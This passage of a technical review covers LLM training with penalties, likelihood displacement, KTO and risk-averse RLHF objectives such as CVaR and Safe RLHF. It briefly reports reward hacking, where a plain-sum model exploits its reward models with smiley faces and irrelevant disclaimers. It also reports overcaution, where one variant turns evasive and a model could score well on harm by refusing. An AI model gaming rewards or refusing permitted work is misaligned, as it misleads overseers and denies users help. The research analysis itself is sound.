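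### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rewards and penalties separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution received +1 if the solution was correct and −1 if it was incorrect. One version of the model learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its incorrect ones.

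The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO and PPO are standard training methods that use both kinds of solution. AIME is a harder mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
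| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone improved the model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH nearly as much as GRPO and PPO did, without reducing the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. Training on rewards alone also improved single-attempt accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it could previously solve with enough attempts. The AIME results are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

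The version trained on incorrect solutions also kept almost all of the original model's entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why penalties do so little damage. First, training stops changing the model's answers to a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong. Second, a penalty barely lowers the score of a token the model was almost certain of. At a probability of 0.99, the score falls by only 0.01. The model therefore keeps its ordinary grammar, even though that grammar appears in every wrong solution.

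A second experiment suggests that penalties bring out abilities a model already has. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. It reached 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, but did not improve with rewards alone.

Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone. Adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the usual weight, the method in the last row of the table, prevented this decline.

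### Where the experiments disagree

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on two models that other researchers had trained to write long chains of reasoning. They used about 40,000 mathematics questions. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy, in percent.

| Model and test | Original | Both | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
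| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B, four tests unlike the training data | 41.3 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B, distracting text in the prompt | 38.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| 7B, four tests unlike the training data | 59.8 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |

Penalties alone did about as well as both signals together, and better when the prompt contained distractions. For the 7B model on AIME, however, matching standard training is little evidence that penalties help, because standard training did not improve on the original model either.

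In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used the same 7B model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found that training on only correct or only incorrect answers damaged its reasoning, while training on both improved it steadily. They agree with Zhu and colleagues that rewards narrow a model's answers and penalties preserve variety, but argue that penalties alone work only for certain models.

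Their third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess answers without reasoning through the problem when it was trained with rewards alone. With penalties alone, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and it eventually wrote garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of it went to irrelevant ones.

The disagreement over the 7B model may come from how each team treated questions that the model always got wrong. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and GRPO penalises none of them. Mu and colleagues calculated these scores before removing the correct answers, so their model received penalties only on questions that it sometimes got right.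 Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer a fixed −1, and Tang and colleagues say they followed the same approach.

In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fixed penalties can make training collapse, especially when every answer in a group is wrong. Collapse became more likely as the penalties grew relative to the rewards. To learn from these groups more safely, they add an imaginary perfect answer when calculating the average. In a group of eight wrong answers, each then gets a penalty of about a third. If one of the eight is right, its value falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and the penalty for each wrong answer grows from 0.35 to 0.50. They also limit how far each update can move the model in response to a penalty.

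With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 50.0% for Zhu and colleagues' weighted method. But Zhu and colleagues had reported 56.7% for their weighted method on the same model. The claimed improvement is three problems, and two runs of the weighted method differed by two.

The best balance between rewards and penalties is also unsettled. Zhu and colleagues weighted rewards at a tenth of penalties, while Tang and colleagues got their best results at a half. Tang and colleagues also found that penalising likely tokens more heavily kept the model's answers varied, while penalising unlikely tokens more heavily narrowed them. The three-answer example shows why, since penalising C, which was already unlikely, raises the favourite's probability from 0.60 to 0.71.

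### Pushing down good answers with bad ones

In that example, each answer has its own score, so penalising one answer can only make the others more likely. A real model computes all its scores from shared internal states. Changing those states to make a bad answer less likely can also make a similar good answer less likely, a failure known as likelihood displacement.

Researchers first studied this mainly in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons instead of first fitting a reward model. DPO increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but that gap can grow while both probabilities fall. If they go from 10% each to 5% and 1%, the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but the model gives it half as often as before, and the lost probability has moved to answers outside the comparison.

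Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that training a model to prefer one answer to another can shift probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. They trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" in response to a single prompt. In ten runs of OLMo-1B, a small language model, each on a different prompt, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

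A simplified model with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. Let the first number measure how negative a word is and the second how plain it is, so that "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). To prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the difference between them, (−1, 1). Each word's score changes by its product with that direction:

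- "No": 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0
- "Never": 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2
- "Yes": (−1) × (−1) + 1 × 1 = +2

If the model started at 80% "No", 10% "Never" and 10% "Yes", it ends at about 52%, 1% and 48%. Training has achieved its stated aim, since "No" is now 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But "Yes" has also become more likely, because "No" and "Never" were both negative and the difference between them pointed away from negativity, towards "Yes".

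Displacement is sometimes harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the lost probability went to "Yes" with a space in front. But when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, so the model's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To remedy this, they measured how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers in each training pair and discarded the most similar pairs, which worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers.

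Reinforcement learning with a checker has a milder version of the problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduces the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases in which training lowers the probability of a correct answer or raises it only slightly. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes this to penalizing wrong answers that resemble correct ones and wrong answers that the model considered unlikely. Unlikely answers matter because a penalty changes their scores more. In the three-answer example, a penalty lowers A's score by 0.4 but lowers the score of C, which is less likely, by 0.9.

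### Sparing the steps that were right

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem often contains many correct steps. A model might set up the right equation, simplify it properly and then lose a minus sign. If a penalty applies equally to every token, the model learns to avoid the correct steps as well as the mistake.

In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They show that the interference between a token in a right answer and one in a wrong answer depends on the product of two similarities, one between the model's internal states at those tokens and the other between the corrections that training makes to the scores. Their method estimates only the similarity between states, which doesn't require calculating a separate gradient for each token.

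For each question, the method collects the internal states from correct answers and finds a limited number of directions (64 worked best in tests) that account for most of the variation among them. It then measures how much of each token's state in a wrong answer lies outside those directions. A token whose state lies mostly inside them, as it should for the correctly set-up equation, receives a lighter penalty, while one whose state lies mostly outside receives close to the full penalty. Correct answers still earn rewards, weighted at 0.1.

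| Model | Original | GRPO | Zhu and colleagues' weighted method | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The figures are average accuracies over six mathematics tests. Lin and colleagues describe the 4B result as a 9.4% gain relative to the weighted method's score, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. They call the weighted method "negative sample reinforcement", although it also learns from correct answers. On AIME 2024, however, the 8B model scored lower with *ResRL* (50.8%) than with the weighted method (55.4%).

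These results support using selective penalties, but higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of less displacement. A direct test would also track how the probabilities of known correct answers change during training.

### Are plausible mistakes better teachers?

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns most from wrong answers that look right, because it can already reject obvious errors. They seem to recommend the opposite of what Razin and colleagues do.

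Di and colleagues trained a separate model to produce convincing wrong answers by reversing the usual reward. The model received the most reward for a wrong final answer with convincing reasoning, and lost reward for breaking the required format. Without the format rule, it could have produced "wrong" answers simply by leaving the answer out. They then took three other models that had already been through reinforcement learning and used DPO to train them to prefer their own correct solutions to these convincing mistakes.

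| Model | Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | RL, then ordinary wrong answers | RL, then plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The scores are averages over seven tests. Plausible mistakes were the only kind of negative sample that improved on reinforcement learning alone for all three models, but the gains were small, between 0.24 and 0.55 percentage points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but in the results, 2.03 is the gap to a version of the 7B model that further training on wrong reasoning had made worse. The stronger finding is that ordinary wrong answers harmed the models, especially the 3B model.

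The conflict with Razin and colleagues may come from different meanings of "similar". Di and colleagues measured plausibility with a reward model, while Razin and colleagues compared internal states. Two solutions can be equally convincing without similar internal states. The plausible mistakes were mostly errors of knowledge, such as using the wrong theorem, so they may have differed from correct solutions more in content than in style. Measuring both kinds of similarity on the same pairs would help settle the question. Until then, a designer who seeks out convincing mistakes should check that the preferred answers are not becoming less likely.

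### From checkers to people

Most of these experiments used a program that checked answers against the correct one. A person, by contrast, may penalise an answer for being false, rude, too long or merely worse than the last one. The update is calculated the same way in both cases, so a person's penalty also moves probability towards the other answers the model was already likely to give. In mathematics this often helps, because a capable model's next most likely answer has a fair chance of being right. But if a user penalises a flattering answer and the next most likely answer flatters her in different words, the penalty will mainly make that second answer more likely.

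Likelihood displacement carries over most directly to human feedback, since DPO trains on comparisons, which people often supply. The results for penalties alone carry over less well. Zhu and colleagues point out that training with a reward model usually subtracts the average score of the batch. An answer that scores 7 would count as positive among answers averaging 6 and as negative among answers averaging 8. "Negative" then means below average rather than wrong, so even as answers improve, some will still be negative and training will make them less likely.

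Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study a setting closer to human reward, in which checkers can detect failure but cannot confirm success. A program that fails a public test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. When Qwen3-4B wrote programs for TACO, a coding benchmark, 64.5% of those that passed the public tests were wrong. When the model checked its own answers to mathematics problems, 95.8% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46.3% of those it accepted.

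Rewarding every answer that passes such a check would reinforce many mistakes. The method therefore penalises rejected answers and gives no reward to accepted ones. It multiplies each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed, so if none passed, the model learns nothing from that question. This avoids lowering the probability of rejected answers when there is no sign of a better answer to replace them. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained with this method solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 50.7% with Zhu and colleagues' weighted method and 48.9% with GRPO. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds favours methods that keep answers varied, so the advantage may be smaller for a user who sees only one answer.

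The method would suit a person whose objections are more reliable than her approval, such as a proofreader who marks errors but does not certify that the rest is correct. It would be less suitable for a teacher who penalizes acceptable responses because the learner has done better before, as participants did with MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog.

### KTO: learning from separate good and bad marks

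DPO needs two answers to the same question. Many people instead rate a single answer, such as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (2024) introduces a method for learning from such ratings, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the psychologists who developed prospect theory.

KTO measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began:

r = log(current probability / original probability).

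It compares r with a reference point z, which reflects how far the model's answers in general have moved from those of the original model. Each marked answer then has a value:

- marked good: λ_G × σ(β(r − z))
- marked bad: λ_B × σ(β(z − r))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how steep it is. Training minimises the average of λ minus the value, where λ is λ_G for answers marked good and λ_B for answers marked bad. It therefore raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones.

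As in prospect theory, the curve flattens in both directions away from the reference point. Training is loss-averse only if the weight on bad marks, λ_B, is larger than the weight on good marks, λ_G. If λ_B is twice λ_G, a bad mark moves the model twice as much as a good mark at the same distance from the reference point. The designer can also use the weights to compensate when one kind of mark is much more common. KTO applies its curve to changes in the model's own probabilities, not to a user's gains and losses, so training with it does not make a model cautious about risky outcomes.

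The flat ends of the curve affect which penalties matter. The table compares KTO with Xu and colleagues' loss for rejected answers, which comes from research on making models forget unwanted material. Each number is the strength of the push against a bad answer, with β and λ_B set to 1 and z set to 0.

| Bad answer's probability compared with the original model | KTO | Xu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
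| 20 times lower | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The same | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 20 times higher | 0.05 | 1.90 |

Both methods weaken the penalty once the model has mostly stopped giving the answer, which limits the damage from endless penalties. KTO also weakens it when the model has come to favour the answer strongly, so a single mistaken thumbs-down barely affects an answer that training has firmly established. But a correct complaint about a bad habit the model picked up during training has just as little effect. Xu and colleagues' loss penalises answers most when the model has come to favour them strongly, which is sensible only if rejections are reliable.

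KTO also partly protects against likelihood displacement. In DPO, the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In KTO, an answer marked good loses value whenever its probability falls relative to the reference point, so training counteracts the drop. A penalty on a similar answer can still lower the good answer's probability, because the two share internal states.

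In the original experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from comparisons, although a single mark contains less information than a comparison. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, says those results showed that KTO outperformed DPO and withstood noisy labels. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy in reasoning models, describes it as robust to unequal numbers of good and bad marks. *KTO* makes the more modest claim that the best loss depends on the setting.

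## Language-model training: non-linear and risk-averse rewards

KTO learns from one mark per answer, but developers often train a language model on several scores at once. One reward model might rate how helpful an answer is, and another how harmless. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes a weighted average as the common way to combine such scores. But with an average, a high score for helpfulness can make up for a very low score for harmlessness.

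Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Both average 0.5, so training on the average favors neither. If the designer adds the logarithms of the scores instead, the first answer gets −2.41 and the second gets −1.39, so the balanced answer earns the higher reward.

Standard algorithms can optimise this rule even though it is non-linear over objectives, because writing an answer is a one-shot task and the sum of logarithms is a new score for that answer. Skalse and Abate's theorem on weighted sums concerns a different kind of rule, which combines a policy's average scores. Like any concave utility, the logarithm also makes the model risk-averse.

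### Bending the harmlessness score

Maura-Rivero and colleagues took their function from economics, where the Inada conditions describe how much people benefit from a good such as bread. More bread always helps, but each extra loaf helps less than the one before. The benefit of one more loaf shrinks to zero as the supply grows, and rises without limit as the supply runs out. A logarithm meets these conditions, but it is undefined for scores of zero or below, which reward models can produce. The researchers therefore use the logarithm only above a threshold τ, with a straight line below it:

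f(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and b(r − τ) otherwise.

They tried a small set of values on validation data and chose τ = 0 and b = 2. Above zero, the resulting function matches SFELLA, the loss-averse function that Smith and colleagues tested in grid worlds. Below zero it is much milder, turning a score of −3 into −6, whereas SFELLA turns it into −19.1. However harmful the answer, one more point of harmlessness never adds more than 2 to the transformed score, so the function lacks the last Inada condition.

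The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and two reward models trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied f only to the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. They used a larger language model to judge the resulting model against one trained on the plain sum of the two scores.

In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that the judge preferred their model on harmlessness 75% of the time, excluding ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons. The table includes ties and also shows the results when the researchers removed one part of the function. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons with the plain-sum model that the new model won, tied and lost, calculated from the reported win rates and ties.

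| Function applied to harmlessness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above zero, double slope below | 34 / 55 / 11 | 42 / 19 / 39 |
| Logarithm above zero, ordinary slope below | 16 / 82 / 2 | 4 / 45 / 51 |
| Straight line above zero, double slope below | 31 / 52 / 17 | 50 / 16 / 34 |

The full function improved harmlessness without measurably reducing helpfulness. But most of the benefit seems to come from doubling the penalty for low scores. Without the logarithm, the model still beat the plain sum on both measures, and by a wider margin on helpfulness. With only the logarithm, the model became evasive and did much worse than the plain sum on helpfulness. The formula doesn't explain why, since this version rewards very high harmlessness scores less than the plain sum does and penalises low scores equally.

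The plain-sum model was also a weak baseline, because it had learned to exploit its reward models by adding smiley faces, catchphrases and irrelevant disclaimers. When a user asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, it agreed that food was a good start and added that it was not a doctor. Because the plain sum gave both scores equal weight, the comparison can't show whether a larger weight on harmlessness would have worked as well. In Smith and colleagues' grid worlds, a large weight on side effects achieved most of what SFELLA did.

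### From one bad answer to the worst answers

The function f depends only on an answer's own score. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, also depends on the other answers the model might have given. If an answer scores 3 and the model's other answers to the same question score 8 or more, the 3 is among the worst outcomes and counts heavily. If most of the others score 0, the same answer may not count at all. A designer therefore can't reproduce CVaR by giving each answer a fixed new score.

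Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, credit Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) with bringing CVaR into RLHF. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of a regularised score,

G = r − β log(current probability / original probability),

where r is the reward model's score. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour, and β sets its strength. Chaudhary and colleagues replace the average of G for each prompt with its CVaR over the worst fraction α of answers. In practice, their method samples answers, ranks them by reward and trains on the lowest.

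Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula that doesn't need a ranking:

CVaR = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − G, 0)].

If four equally likely answers score 9, 8, 7 and 0, and α is one half, the worst two average 3.5. At η = 7, only the last answer falls short of η, by 7, so the average shortfall is 1.75 and the formula gives 7 − 2 × 1.75 = 3.5. At η = 9 it gives 3, and at η = 0 it gives 0.

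For any fixed η, this is an ordinary reward with a bend at η. Points above η add nothing, and each point below it subtracts 1/α. Unlike the bend in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' function, this one moves as the model changes. A second, small network learns η for each prompt and risk level.

When the KL penalty is inside the CVaR, the best policy is the same at every risk level, provided the model can set its probabilities freely for each prompt. Suppose a model originally gives answers A and B equally often, A scores 1, B scores 0, and β is 1. The ordinary objective is highest when the model gives A 73% of the time. A's regularised score is then 1 − ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.62, and B's is 0 − ln(0.27/0.5) = 0.62. Because the two scores are equal, the average over the worst tenth of answers is the same as the overall average. CVaR can never exceed the overall average, which is already at its maximum,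 so no cautious policy does better. The same argument works for any number of answers. The risk level can therefore affect the result only because real models are limited in the probabilities they can set and training is imperfect.

### A model with a risk setting

Liu and colleagues trained a single model to work at a range of risk levels, so that an operator could choose the level, α, when using it. A small network takes α as input and mixes five sets of extra parameters, which make the model about 1% larger. In the main tests, the researchers trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at levels in between.

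The table shows average scores, where higher is better, over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers in two of the three tasks. For harm avoidance, the score is the harm predicted by a cost model, with the sign reversed. For film reviews, it is the predicted probability that the text is positive.

| Model | Harm avoidance, worst 20% | Harm avoidance, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
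|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with a risk setting | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched separate models trained for each risk level. An untrained model given the risk level in its prompt scored only 0.98 on the worst 20% in the harm task. A language-model judge also rated the adjustable model close to the separate ones, which won 49% to 56% of comparisons across the three tasks.

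In the review task, training at α = 0.9 left the worst answers less positive than before training, although the wider average improved. The more cautious model, trained on the worst tenth, also scored lower over the worst 80%, at 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the model trained at α = 0.9. The review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

In the harm task, the cautious model did better at both levels. This result can't be a simple trade between the tail and the average. It is consistent with the risk level affecting how well training works. The comparison has no model trained on the plain average, so it can't show the full loss in performance from caution relative to ordinary RLHF. It also doesn't measure helpfulness in the harm task, where a model could score well by refusing to answer.

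Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. They also bound the loss at risk levels between those used in training. This bound assumes that the model is already nearly optimal at the trained levels and does not show that training achieves this.

Liu and colleagues found no accepted procedure for choosing α in any field that uses CVaR. The setting can also make a model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, the researchers recommend limiting users to a validated range and recording the levels they choose.

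### Limiting harm across the whole distribution

Safe RLHF, an earlier method, keeps helpfulness and harm separate by maximising a helpfulness reward while holding the average harm cost below a limit. Like the courier firm's constraint, this limit lets many very safe answers offset a few terrible ones.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of harm with the original model's. It is as if each model's answers were sorted from least to most harmful and compared rank by rank. If the new model's answer is no more harmful at any rank, its distribution of harm is better by a standard called first-order stochastic dominance.

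The training objective is weaker than this. It averages the improvements over all ranks, counting ranks that get worse as zero, and requires the average to be at least 10. Suppose the original model's costs at four ranks are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the new model's are −20, −20, −20 and 25. The improvements average 15, so the new model meets the requirement even though its worst quarter of answers has become far more harmful.

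The researchers prove that the fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, which in the example is 15 − 5 = 10. A designer can also weight the ranks to target the average, CVaR or many other measures of risk, and the same relationship holds. Meeting the requirement guarantees a reduction of 10 in the chosen measure only if no weighted rank gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. With CVaR weights, the example would fail the requirement because only the worst ranks would count.

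They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and trained each version three times. The cost model used in training classified answers as safe or unsafe, and the reward model scored their helpfulness. The last column gives the percentage of harmlessness comparisons with Safe RLHF that each version won, tied and lost. These comparisons used HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

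| Version | Judged safe | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | Lower | 12 / 20 / 68 |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | Comparable | 38 / 22 / 40 |
| Weight on a single rank | 88% | Lower | 40 / 29 / 32 |
| CVaR weights | 97% | Lower | 29 / 47 / 25 |
| Exponentially rising weights | 96% | Comparable | 28 / 52 / 20 |

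Chittepu and colleagues describe their models as safer than both baselines, but the first two versions of their method in the table had a slightly lower share of safe answers than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had the highest share. It reduced the worst costs, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers were less helpful, as one might expect from an objective that depends only on the tail. Exponential weights look like a better compromise, since they improved safety without a clear loss of helpfulness.

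The CVaR version had a smaller advantage on HarmBench, where it won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%. Both figures varied by about seven points between runs. Part of the advantage in the "judged safe" column may therefore be specific to the cost model used in training.

### Games between answers

The methods so far start from a reward score, whereas Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts how often people would prefer one answer to another. Training becomes a game between two language models, each trained to produce answers preferred to the other's. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that this game still averages preferences over opponents' answers, so it ignores how much those preferences vary.

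Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of beating each of the opponent's answers. Answer B always beats half of them but has only a 20% chance against the rest. Both win 60% of the time on average. A risk-sensitive preference game that uses CVaR over the worst half counts only the half of the opponent's answers that each does worst against, so A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.2. The same approach can apply to prompts or groups of annotators, which would help detect an answer that one group likes and another strongly dislikes.

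In an ordinary preference game, the two players' chances of winning always add up to 1, so a developer can train one model against itself instead of maintaining two. Risk sensitivity might be expected to remove this advantage, because the players' CVaR values don't always add up to 1. If each player has an even chance of a payoff of 1 or 0, each has a CVaR of 0 over the worst half of outcomes, and the two values add up to 0.

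Horwitz and colleagues prove that training a single model against itself still works. One player's payoff is 1 minus the other's, and adding 1 to every payoff raises CVaR by 1. The players' objectives therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect which answer is best. With a KL penalty, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

Another problem is that estimating the risk from a few samples makes risky answers look safer than they are. In the example, B's true value is 0.2. If training samples two of the opponent's answers and uses the lower result, the estimate is 0.2 three times out of four and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.4. Repeating the process doesn't remove this bias. Horwitz and colleagues add a second, faster learning process that tracks and corrects it.

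They report that risk-sensitive training caused no statistically significant drop in how often people were predicted to prefer the model, and that it consistently improved safety results, including on kinds of harm excluded from training. They call this robustness without a "performance tax", but the lack of a significant drop doesn't rule out a small one.

### Where to put zero

A function that bends at a particular score makes sense only if that score has a fixed meaning, but comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model do not determine the zero point. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.5 and 0.3. With Maura-Rivero and colleagues' function, A totals 2 − 2 = 0 and B totals 0.5 + ln(1.3) = 0.76, so B wins. Now add 2 to every harmlessness score, which fits the same human judgements equally well. A then totals 2.69 and B totals 1.69, so A wins.

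Because people compare answers to the same prompt, their choices leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, rather than a single constant overall. A score of −1 might mean a poor answer to a question about cooking but an excellent answer to a request for help with a prison escape. Reward models may learn sensible offsets because they share parameters across prompts, but the comparisons do not require it.

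Maura-Rivero and colleagues choose the threshold in their function by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best results, which was zero. This fits the threshold to one reward model, so a developer who retrains that model would need to search for a new threshold. The researchers list better ways to choose it as important future work.

CVaR doesn't require a preset threshold because its threshold, η, is calculated from the scores. If every score rises by 2, η and the CVaR of every policy also rise by 2, so the best policy stays the same. But whether CVaR also removes the separate constants depends on which answers the method pools.

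| Method | Same constant added for every prompt | Different constants for different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with a fixed threshold | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| CVaR for each prompt (Liu and colleagues) | Cancels | Cancels |
| Weighted ranks across all prompts (Chittepu and colleagues) | Cancels | Can change the choice |
| Preference game | No score to shift | No score to shift |

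Chittepu and colleagues compare their model's costs with the original model's, so a constant added to every cost cancels out. But they rank answers to all prompts together, so if the cost model assigns high costs to every answer about medicine, those answers will fill the worst ranks whether or not they are harmful. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so even a constant added to every cost can change whether a model meets the limit. To make the comparison fair, Chittepu and colleagues set that limit at −10 after finding that the original model's average cost was about zero.

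Preference games use probabilities, which mean the same thing on every prompt, so a 50% chance of winning is always an even match. A designer who wants to keep reward scores could get a similar effect by measuring each answer against a reference answer to the same prompt, but the result would depend on how good the reference is.

### When the worst scores are mistakes

A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to low scores, and some of those will be errors. Suppose a reward model gives very low scores to 2% of answers. Half of these are harmful, and the other half are harmless answers that it misjudges, such as advice on the safe dose of a common medicine. The misjudged answers have a weight of 1% in an ordinary average but 50% in CVaR over the worst 2%, so training would discourage useful medical advice as strongly as real harm. A harmful answer with a mistakenly high score never enters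 the tail, so making α smaller gives more weight to false alarms without correcting missed harm.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse a related problem, in which an adversary reverses some of the human comparisons. The agent receives one comparison per episode, always against the same reference trajectory, and the adversary can reverse at most C of them over K episodes. The researchers bound the agent's total regret, here the CVaR it loses over all episodes by not using the best policy. Apart from smaller terms and logarithmic factors, the bound grows as

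(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how sensitive people's choices are to differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy choices, and the second is the cost of corruption. Reducing α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20. This is an upper limit on the damage, so actual losses may be smaller.

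Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it has little other evidence about, since one false answer can do the most damage there. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that an upper limit on the number of reversals is known, and that the agent can solve its planning problem exactly. Each of these assumptions is hard to guarantee for a language model.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem with nine possible choices and four outcomes. With 20 reversals in 6,000 episodes and α = 0.2, its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, roughly half that of a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that treated all feedback as honest sometimes had lower regret than either, but its uncertainty estimates became unreliable as reversals increased. At 80 reversals, the true reward fell outside its estimated range in every trial. Ni and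 Lai don't report how much average reward the agent gave up by pursuing CVaR.

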